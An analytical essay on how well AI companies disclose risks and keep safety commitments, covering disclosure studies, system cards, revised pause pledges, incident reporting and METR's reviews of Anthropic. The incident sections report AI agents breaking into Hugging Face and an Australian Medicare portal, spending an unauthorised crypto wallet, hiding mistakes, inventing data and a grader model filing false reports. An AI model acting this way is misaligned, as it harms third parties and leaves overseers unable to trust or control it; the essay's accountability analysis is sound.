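Naming a risk is one of the easiest disclosures a company can make. A bank can say that criminals might use AI to defraud its customers without revealing anything about its defences. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) checked whether large companies do even this much in *Unmitigated?*, a study from the research group MIT FutureTech.

The study covered the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. It used 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, most of them collected in January and February 2026. A language model flagged passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and people checked the results. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

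Of the 100 largest companies, 32% didn't acknowledge any risks. For the largest 1,000, the estimate is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%. The estimate is higher because companies further down the list were less likely to acknowledge any risks, and each company in the random sample represents nine. Few of the 100 largest could argue that AI is irrelevant to them, since 96 use it in their operations or products.

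Discrimination was the risk that the top 100 companies acknowledged most often (41%), followed by weapons and cyberattacks (35%). Saeri and colleagues found no correlation between how severe 272 AI risk experts rated a risk and how many companies acknowledged it. None of the top 100 mentioned the danger that competition pushes developers to release unsafe systems, which the experts rated among the most severe. Of the 13 companies in that group that develop general-purpose models, 11 acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against human goals or values.

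Unravelling theory assumes that buyers care about the quality in question. A customer cares whether an AI product discriminates against job applicants, because it may end up in court, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a model that won't help a stranger build a weapon. When outsiders bear most of the harm, as with chemical emissions, the company loses little by staying silent. This fits most of the MIT results, though weapons and cyberattacks ranked second, perhaps because companies fear attacks on their own systems.

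Companies were again more willing to share good news. Of the top 100, 71 described at least one measure against AI risks, slightly more than the 68 that named a risk. They rarely linked measures to risks, so readers often can't tell what a measure is supposed to prevent.

The study left out OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important developers, because they weren't listed on a stock exchange. The researchers may also have missed documents. They emailed companies to invite corrections, but only 16 of the 173 that received the email replied. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the results. The study's main limit is that a company may manage a risk well without mentioning it publicly. Saeri and colleagues accept this, but point out that outsiders can't distinguish such a company from one that does nothing.

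### A form that doesn't require companies to name a risk

Saeri and colleagues think version 2.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire improves on the first version. Their main criticism is that it has no questions about which AI risks organisations face or which safeguard addresses which risk, so a company could describe its whole process for managing risk without naming any risks.

This criticism is largely fair. Some tick-boxes mention particular dangers, and one question lets filers describe situations in which their systems could pose an intolerable risk. But a tick next to "internal red teaming" doesn't show which danger the testers were looking for, and an auditor can't judge the testing without knowing that.

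They propose that every large company report on a short common list of risks, with additions for its sector and its role in AI. For example, a bank would also cover fraud, and a company that deploys AI would cover the risks of several AI systems interacting. They also point to ISO/IEC 42001, which requires an organisation to list every control in the standard and justify including or excluding it. That record is mostly for the organisation and its auditors, but a public form could work the same way. For each risk, a company would have to choose one of three answers: "we manage this risk", "this risk doesn't apply to us, because..." or "we haven't assessed it".

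The third option would help with the problem Dye described, because a company that hasn't looked for a danger could no longer be mistaken for one hiding a bad result. A company could still tick the wrong box, but a large developer would find it awkward to publish "we haven't assessed it" about biological weapons, and a false "we manage this risk" would at least give an auditor a definite claim to test.

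Experience with climate reporting suggests that making such a form compulsory would have an effect, although Grossman's model implies it would add nothing. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of British listed companies, which were already free to publish their emissions. After the government required them to include the figures in their annual reports, they cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers.

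## Do AI companies do what their published commitments say?

A company that promises to manage a risk may not keep the promise. To check, someone has to turn the promise into specific questions and look for evidence of what the company did. The first thorough check of AI companies' promises covered eight voluntary commitments that the White House secured from developers. Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed them in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

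### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes/no indicators. For the red-teaming commitment, the indicators are whether a company's own staff attack its models, whether outsiders do, and whether the tests cover all the risks the commitment lists. The researchers searched for documents that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with the full team.

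The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), ahead of Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%). Apple came last with four points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. These figures describe the end of 2024, and the companies have published a great deal since.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They scored next lowest on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where they averaged 34% and eight scored zero. A zero on rewards is stronger evidence that a company is doing nothing, because a reward only works if people know about it, whereas a company may have good reason to keep its security measures private.

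The best result, 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images, overstates what the companies did. Half of them had no models that produce audio or images and got the points automatically. The other eight averaged 84%.

Some commitments were too vague to test properly. For instance, companies promised to work on "protecting children" without saying how. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for this commitment because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents detection of abuse material. They credited any constructive step because the White House had set no minimum.

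A high score also doesn't show that signing changed what a company does. All 16 companies published what their models can do, which they had good commercial reasons to do anyway. The seven that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need to compare the signers with similar companies that hadn't signed, but most of the large American developers had signed.

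Two later indexes measured some of the same practices. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests that developers have become more open about how they protect model weights, although it covered a different group of companies. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, which uses evidence collected until 3 June, has a section on risk assessment that grades companies on the tests they have carried out, not the ones they have promised. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each got a C+ in that section, and four of the nine companies failed it.

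The institute also concluded that public messaging from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI doesn't match how the companies behave commercially or what they say about legislation. It called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". That judgement comes from a panel of seven experts who chose their own weights and whose individual grades are confidential. It is therefore harder to check than the scores in the White House study, each of which has a published reason. Both later projects also use different questions, so they can't show whether the 53% average would be higher today.

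### Grading the text of a promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by the research group SaferAI in December 2025, assesses the content of companies' safety frameworks, not whether the companies follow them. SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice from each of the 12 frameworks would have scored 54%.

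These scores are based only on what the companies wrote. A company could score well while ignoring its own framework, and one with a very thin framework could still test its models carefully. SaferAI acknowledges this and adds that it checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

The wording of commitments still matters to anyone who later wants to test a company's conduct against them. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often relied on unmeasurable terms such as "severe". Most frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, so a company could briefly consider a pause, continue development and still comply.

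A company can look more reliable by making vague promises than by making precise ones. Suppose one developer promises outside testers four weeks with every new model and gives them three. Another promises "appropriate external testing" and gives them a day. Only the first has broken its promise, although it allowed much more testing. A count of broken promises is misleading unless readers also know what each company promised.

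### Late, missing and thin system cards

A promise to publish system cards is easy to check, and several important models have arrived without one.

In April 2025, Nolan and Kahn wrote that Google appeared to have broken promises made to the US government and at international summits by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card (*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, 2025). Google called the release experimental and published a card later that month. People were already using the model by then, so the card came too late to help them decide whether to start.

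OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the same month and did not plan to publish a card for it. *Lacking AI Safety Net, Some Powerful Models Come With Trust Issues* quotes a spokesperson explaining that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model". Whether this broke a promise depends on what "current" means in the White House commitments of July 2023, which covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". If it means July 2023, the commitments covered GPT-4.1, which was better than the GPT-4 of that time. If it means the day of a model's release, they probably didn't, because stronger models were already available.

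xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card. The company said it had tested the model internally, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, but outsiders had no results to look at. A card followed in August. xAI had not signed the White House commitments, so the omission didn't breach them, but customers still had to do without the information for several weeks.

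A more complicated case came in March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and a more expensive version, GPT-5.4 Pro. The system card covered only Thinking. Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026) argued in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* that OpenAI had released what was probably the world's best model for several dangerous tasks without publishing any safety tests of it. They later corrected the post, because Pro is probably the same model as Thinking with extra computing power to make several attempts at an answer and choose the best. OpenAI had given a similar reason when it referred readers to the o3 card for an earlier model, o3-pro.

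OpenAI's reasoning is plausible but incomplete. The company tested the Pro version of GPT-5 for biological risks because extra computing power can improve performance and the underlying model was close to one of OpenAI's danger thresholds. Mahajan and his co-author found no public sign of a similar test for GPT-5.4 Pro. They noticed the gap only because they had accidentally run a test on an earlier Pro model, at a cost of $6,000.

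A system card can also be published on time but omit information. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that Anthropic overstated how far outsiders could verify its claims, understated how serious some declines in safety were, and stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. It also finds comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and regards the problem as common to the leading developers.

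Even careful model cards are hard to compare. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that developers often test different things, and that two companies reporting the same benchmark may have used different versions, tools or settings. A reader can therefore confirm that both companies published a card without being able to tell which model did better.

### When a company changes its promise

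A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by rewriting it. Anthropic's original safety policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had also weakened or abandoned unilateral pledges to pause. It also found that some companies had made their pledges depend on what competitors do, and its reviewers called these changes a "moving goalpost".

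A serious argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops while its rivals carry on, the less careful companies will build the most powerful models, and the world may be no safer. A company that now believes this is also more honest if it withdraws the pledge than if it leaves a promise on its website that it would not honour.

But a unilateral pledge was valuable because it applied even if rivals carried on. Anthropic and OpenAI now say they support the option of a pause, provided that developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify. They haven't defined what would trigger the pause or end it. Neither company can break this promise until those conditions are met, so nobody can test it.

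A promise that a company can revise is evidence of what the company was willing to commit to on the day it was published. How well it predicts later conduct depends on how hard it is to keep. A pledge to pause is hardest to keep when a company has a powerful new model and its rivals are close behind, which is also when the company has most reason to rewrite the pledge. Anthropic's pledge was therefore weak evidence of what it would do in that situation even before February 2026. A promise to publish a system card is better evidence because it is easy to keep and would be embarrassing to withdraw.

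A company's promises are most informative when keeping them is expensive. Because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. The refusal is better evidence about those two limits than any policy document could be, but weaker evidence about Anthropic's other limits. The same index reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all once banned military uses and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

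Revisions also cause a practical problem for auditors. Suppose a company's policy requires 40 hours of testing before a release. The company releases a model after 25 hours of testing in March, then lowers the requirement to 20 hours in April. An auditor who arrives in May and applies the current policy would pass the March release. The auditor has to use the version that applied in March, which is possible only if the company kept it.

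*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification, and that, without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. Some companies do have a procedure for changes, such as OpenAI, whose *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026 has a chapter on how the company updates the document and approves the changes. A dated public archive with a reason for each change would let readers see when a company lowered its standards, though it would not stop the company from doing so.

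### OpenAI's 19 published incidents

Incident reports are a different kind of evidence because they show what happened when safeguards failed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then set up a public page for cases in which its models act against instructions or without permission. The page had 19 cases by 16 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

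One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and used the money to finish a task. In both cases, the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether this was allowed. Other models hid mistakes or invented data. In the most recent case, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit false reports about its own findings.

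No system card or Hiroshima filing had given outsiders this much detail about how OpenAI's controls fail. In the hospital case, for example, the automated grader did not consistently flag the agent's unauthorised access and marked some of the resulting answers correct, which could teach a model that breaking in is rewarded. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading and blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, and an auditor could check both changes.

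However, most of the incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. It did not find the 26 June cryptocurrency payment until September. Forlini dates the earliest case to January, but Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, date one to the previous October.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, sets rules for future cases. Any employee can flag a suspected incident. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, take longer, although the company may issue an early notice. The time limits are therefore loosest for incidents that affect third parties, who may urgently need to know.

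Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, was only partly right in telling Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no framework with explicit disclosure standards. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed the EU's Code of Practice, whose safety chapter gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know about it.

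The same article concerns an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. Outside researchers made it public, according to SiliconANGLE, and Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks. OpenAI distinguished this incident, which it had seen as a research finding, from the Hugging Face attack, which had security consequences for another company. The distinction is reasonable, but it shows that disclosure can depend heavily on how a company classifies an event in the first few days.

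### The Australian breach

The best-documented delay concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the following dates from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

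| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 at most |
| From that record until OpenAI emailed the agency responsible | 12 August to 10 September | 29 at least |
| From the email until the Prime Minister's office knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

The first delay happened because OpenAI didn't notice the breach until it went back through what it described as billions of test and training runs. Rules requiring faster publication would not have shortened this delay, because the company did not yet know about the breach.

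The second delay is harder to excuse because the security team already had a record of the breach. It took at least four more weeks to tell the agency, and did so by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI's new rules might not have sped up the notification much, since a breach of a government system involves a third party.

The Australian prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). That criticism is fair for about 83 of the 92 days, but the government was mostly responsible for the last nine. Staff didn't see the email until the day after it arrived, and then spent several days confirming the problem before senior officials heard about it.

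Ranking companies by how many incidents they publish would be a mistake. OpenAI's 19 cases are the ones it found and chose to disclose, and a company that searches harder will find more. Such a ranking could penalise companies for being honest, as could a ranking of the Hiroshima reports.

### What outsiders can't see

OpenAI said in September that decisions about AI should rest on evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves" (reported in Constantin, 2026, *Not solved*). Almost every test described here falls short of that standard, because outsiders can score only what a company makes visible.

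In the White House study, a zero meant that the researchers had found no adequate public document. Companies had promised to publish such documents only under the commitment on public reporting, so a company could keep its other commitments without publishing proof and still score zero on them. If 60 of 100 companies followed a practice and half of those published proof, researchers working from public documents would report 30% compliance instead of the true 60%. Of the 70 companies with a zero, 30 would be doing what they promised, but the scores would not distinguish them from the other 40.

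The scores could also overstate compliance. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves and left out leaks and press reports. They did this for fairness, since each company then controls its own score, but a company could also earn a point by describing a practice it had since abandoned. Their average of 53% could therefore be higher or lower than the real rate of compliance.

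People with inside access can sometimes tell secrecy from non-compliance, as METR tried to do when it reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. Public records alone are often not enough. For example, they showed no breach of the Medicare portal on 1 July 2026, probably because OpenAI didn't yet know about it. They still showed none on 1 September, although OpenAI's security team had known for at least 20 days.

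## Who checks the disclosures, and how independent are they?

An outside reviewer with access to a company's internal information can sometimes establish facts that readers of its public documents can't. METR, the non-profit that has tested models for OpenAI, reviewed parts of two Anthropic risk reports in 2026. The value of those reviews to a reader depends on what METR could see, what it could publish, and how free it was to disagree.

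### METR's review of a "low" risk rating

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers February to July and runs to 186 pages, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on its security content. In the report, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company's explanation that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, although its own arguments "likely still support" the "very low" rating.

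Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. Another is that it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects all of its behaviour and that Anthropic doesn't know about. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on the misalignment being absent, which is the hardest part for an outsider to check.

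Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains material missing from the public one, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR states that the changes it made after Anthropic's feedback were minor and did not affect its conclusions.

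METR's best guess was that Anthropic's rating was right. A model might not cause a catastrophe because its training has kept it from pursuing harmful goals, because the company's safeguards would stop it, or because it isn't capable enough. METR agreed with the rating mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. That reassurance weakens as models become more capable, so readers can't assume the July rating applies to models Anthropic has built since.

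Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This second criticism is the more damaging. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. If the company's methods give a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low, but also 70% of the time when it is high, then a "low" rating brings the reader's 10% down only to about 8%. If the methods missed a high risk just 10% of the time, the same rating would bring it down to about 1%. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.)

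The internal version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because it included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report. A reader of the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, even if every statement in it was true. Anthropic may have withheld the examples for security reasons, but those reasons would then have kept the facts that count most against the company out of the public report.

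Reading a company's documents, even internal ones, can't reveal problems the company hasn't noticed. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that a classifier meant to catch dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons had a gap for eleven months before anyone noticed. A reviewer who read all the company's paperwork during those months would have missed it too. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from such weapons for the earlier period.

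Testing the system itself is more likely to reveal weaknesses. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported similar results from OpenAI, where a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also had three weeks. Both exercises found weaknesses that the companies' staff could fix, but neither produced a rating of overall risk.

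Anthropic's risk report also includes a review of the report's argument by one of the company's models. The Next Web reports that the company gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code for this review. That is wider access than METR had in October. The model may well find errors, but the report is partly about whether models like this one can be trusted, so its review can't serve as an outside check.

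### METR staff inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced a different arrangement five days before METR published the October review. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a METR team has started work on those terms.

The team has six members. Anthropic gives them laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly matching what its own risk assessment staff have. It encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This is a big improvement on one long document. An evaluator who reads in a risk report that staff investigate every alert from the monitoring system can now ask the person who investigates them, and look for an alert that nobody investigated.

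METR will also publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up the veto over publication that it held for the October review. Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

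The right to comment matters because it lets the evaluator at least warn readers that something important is missing. Under a veto, readers can't tell a review that found nothing from one that never appeared. METR had a version of this right in its earlier work, and its statements about redactions appear at the top of its reviews, where a hurried reader will see them.

Anthropic says it uses evaluators instead of publishing everything because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It says evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. The other evaluators it names are SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and Accenture. Accenture is a very large consulting firm, so anyone relying on its findings has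 reason to ask what other business it does with Anthropic.

Giving outsiders access also creates a security risk for the company. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to publicly available models and had later probed its public systems for weaknesses. It believes they got no sensitive information. A team with employee-like access is a more attractive target than one with access only to a public model, so some of Anthropic's caution about sharing information outside the company is reasonable.

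### What the public got from closer access

The first results appeared on 5 November, when METR published two documents about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster research matters for risk because it leaves safeguards and outside checks less time to keep up. METR had seen the private version of the August report and a large amount of other internal data.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by warning that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could speed up other AI developers. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also says Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, which is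 much broader than the categories in the October announcement.

The public therefore has to trust METR about a lot. That is still better than trusting Anthropic, because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer. But other experts can't examine the redacted evidence and reach their own conclusions, and METR acknowledges that much of it was open to more than one interpretation.

In the companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Differences between the public and private versions of the August report help explain why METR was less comfortable than a public reader would have been. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026),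 the public version described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than the company's public sentence did. That sentence was accurate, but it would have been equally accurate if the factor had been 1.2, and readers had no way to know that the company was so close to the number it had chosen to mention. In this case, inside access let METR find out which of the many situations consistent with a true statement the company was actually in.

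The table compares these two reviews with one from May, of the same section in Anthropic's February report.

| METR's review | What Anthropic claimed | What METR worked from | METR on the rating | METR on the case for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2026 | Risk from automated research is very low | The report and some non-public material | Agreed | Inadequate |
| 20 October 2026 | Risk from misalignment is low | The internal version of the report | Agreed, as a best guess | "Far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment |
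| 5 November 2026 | Risk from automated research is low | The private report and extensive internal data | Agreed | A warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |

In May the problem was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models. METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. Anthropic planned to revise the public report, and METR published a second review to cover the expected changes.

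A company could truthfully summarise all three reviews as "METR agrees with our assessment". An auditor bound by the accounting standards described earlier couldn't express agreement without sufficient evidence, however likely the claim seemed. Under those standards, METR's "best guess" in October would be closer to a refusal to conclude than to a clean opinion. METR has also said in the past that it did not mean to claim it had audited anyone, so readers should not treat its reviews as audits.

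### The White House accord

Six companies have promised to have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether their internal controls work. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon, which have both filed Hiroshima reports, are not signatories. Under the accord, the companies also monitor risks and set up the controls, and an independent committee of each company's board oversees the findings and the response.

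The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published deadlines that the companies had agreed with a government task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

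Stan points out that these voluntary commitments set no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, even if no one had examined anything yet.

On the other terms, the accord mostly leaves the choice to the companies:

- **Selection and payment.** Each company hires its own auditor. That is also how financial audits work, but there the law decides who may act as an auditor and what disqualifies them.
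- **Criteria.** The standards due in January are internal ones, so the companies write them. They are also due a month after the auditor is hired, which means that a company may still be drafting its standards when it negotiates the scope of the audit.
- **Publication.** None of the five dated commitments is to publish what the auditor finds. The board committee will presumably see it, but customers and other governments may not.

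Anthropic describes the pledge as covering "auditors or evaluators", whose work can be very different. A company could satisfy the pledge by hiring either an evaluator who attacks a model for three weeks or a firm that checks whether managers signed the right forms, though ideally it would hire both.

Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord has a serious loophole because it doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Her examples include an evaluator who helped design the controls and then approves them, and one whose contract excludes the main risks. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria,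 and submit to outside review of their own work.

Schellman sells accredited assessments of this kind, so it would gain customers if these proposals became standard practice. That interest doesn't weaken her case for disclosing conflicts and scope. It matters more where she recommends accreditation and minimum qualifications, because those could favour established firms over small research groups. She accepts that accountants and technical evaluators have different skills and that both are necessary. Financial auditors know how to test records, but few could have found the vulnerabilities that METR found in three weeks.

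### The argument about METR's independence

SE Gyges (2026) makes a similar objection to the arrangement at Anthropic in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is not a meaningful check because its staff are too close to Anthropic's, there are too few of them, and they have no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Under the rules for financial auditors, SE Gyges argues, METR would probably have to step aside. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally have a conflict of interest.

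METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre which also hosts some of those companies' staff. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR also says that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its process and some of its judgement calls. Because a company can stop inviting an evaluator, the evaluator has to consider whether its work will put future invitations at risk.

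Anthropic compares the embedded team to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. Both have daily access, but a bank examiner works for a public authority that has a legal right to be there and the power to order changes. METR has neither, which is the core of SE Gyges's complaint.

Defenders reply that nobody else can do this work yet, and that an invited expert is much better than none. Few people know how to test whether a model is hiding its abilities, and many of them know each other because the field is small. A rule against all social ties might leave only evaluators who don't understand what they are looking at. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, stresses that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The objection about numbers may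 be the easiest to answer, since METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August.

METR's published work is better evidence of its independence than either side's arguments. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate" while Anthropic still had a veto, which a reviewer under the company's control would be unlikely to do. But METR accepted the company's overall rating in all three reviews. The ratings may have been right, or METR may have felt free to criticise the reasoning but not to announce that a partner was dangerous. Its independence will only really be tested when it thinks the risk is high, and no such case has been made public.

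In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra says she thinks much of the talk about auditing and verifying is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Even a completely independent auditor would face this problem. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether their training has simply taught the models to do well on such tests. Companies also don't make standardised claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute. If the auditor has to rely on private judgement, as METR largely did in November, other researchers can't learn from the evidence and the methods stay unsettled. Cotra would therefore make more of the evidence public, which Anthropic's redactions prevented.

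### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

Even an honest finding may have no effect. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, is an attempt to measure how often findings do. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classified 211 of these as unfavourable test results about an identifiable model or developer that could point to a real safety hazard, judged by developers' own published frameworks.

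They looked for a company response that was public, specific and in proportion to the problem for each of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. A changed model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access counted if the company publicly linked it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%).

The 154 include any flaw that a developer fixed without mentioning it, or fixed publicly without crediting the evaluator, so companies did not necessarily ignore 86% of the warnings. If they quietly fixed half of the 154, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. Companies sometimes have a decent reason for silence, because announcing a fix can draw attention to older versions that still have the flaw. But the public record would look the same if they had fixed almost none.

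The study could also be biased in the other direction, because it covers only published reports and so leaves out anything a company vetoed or redacted. If companies are more inclined to block findings they don't intend to act on, the published ones give too favourable a picture.

Governments did little more. The Belfer Center researchers found some documented effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action. After comparing AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, they recommend formal procedures for access, company responses, repairs and follow-up checks. A company could adopt a modest version in its voluntary report by listing the past year's outside findings and its response to each. Disagreeing and giving a reason would be an acceptable response, and readers would no longer have to guess whether the company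 had made a repair secretly or not at all.

### Changing who picks and pays the auditor in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether paying an auditor corrupts the audit comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it with the state's pollution regulator and published it as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

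Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee. Auditors knew that a plant that didn't like its results could hire a more lenient auditor next time.

The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly selected about half for a new system that differed from the old one in several ways:

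1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could neither choose its auditor nor drop one.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers visited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. These visits are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

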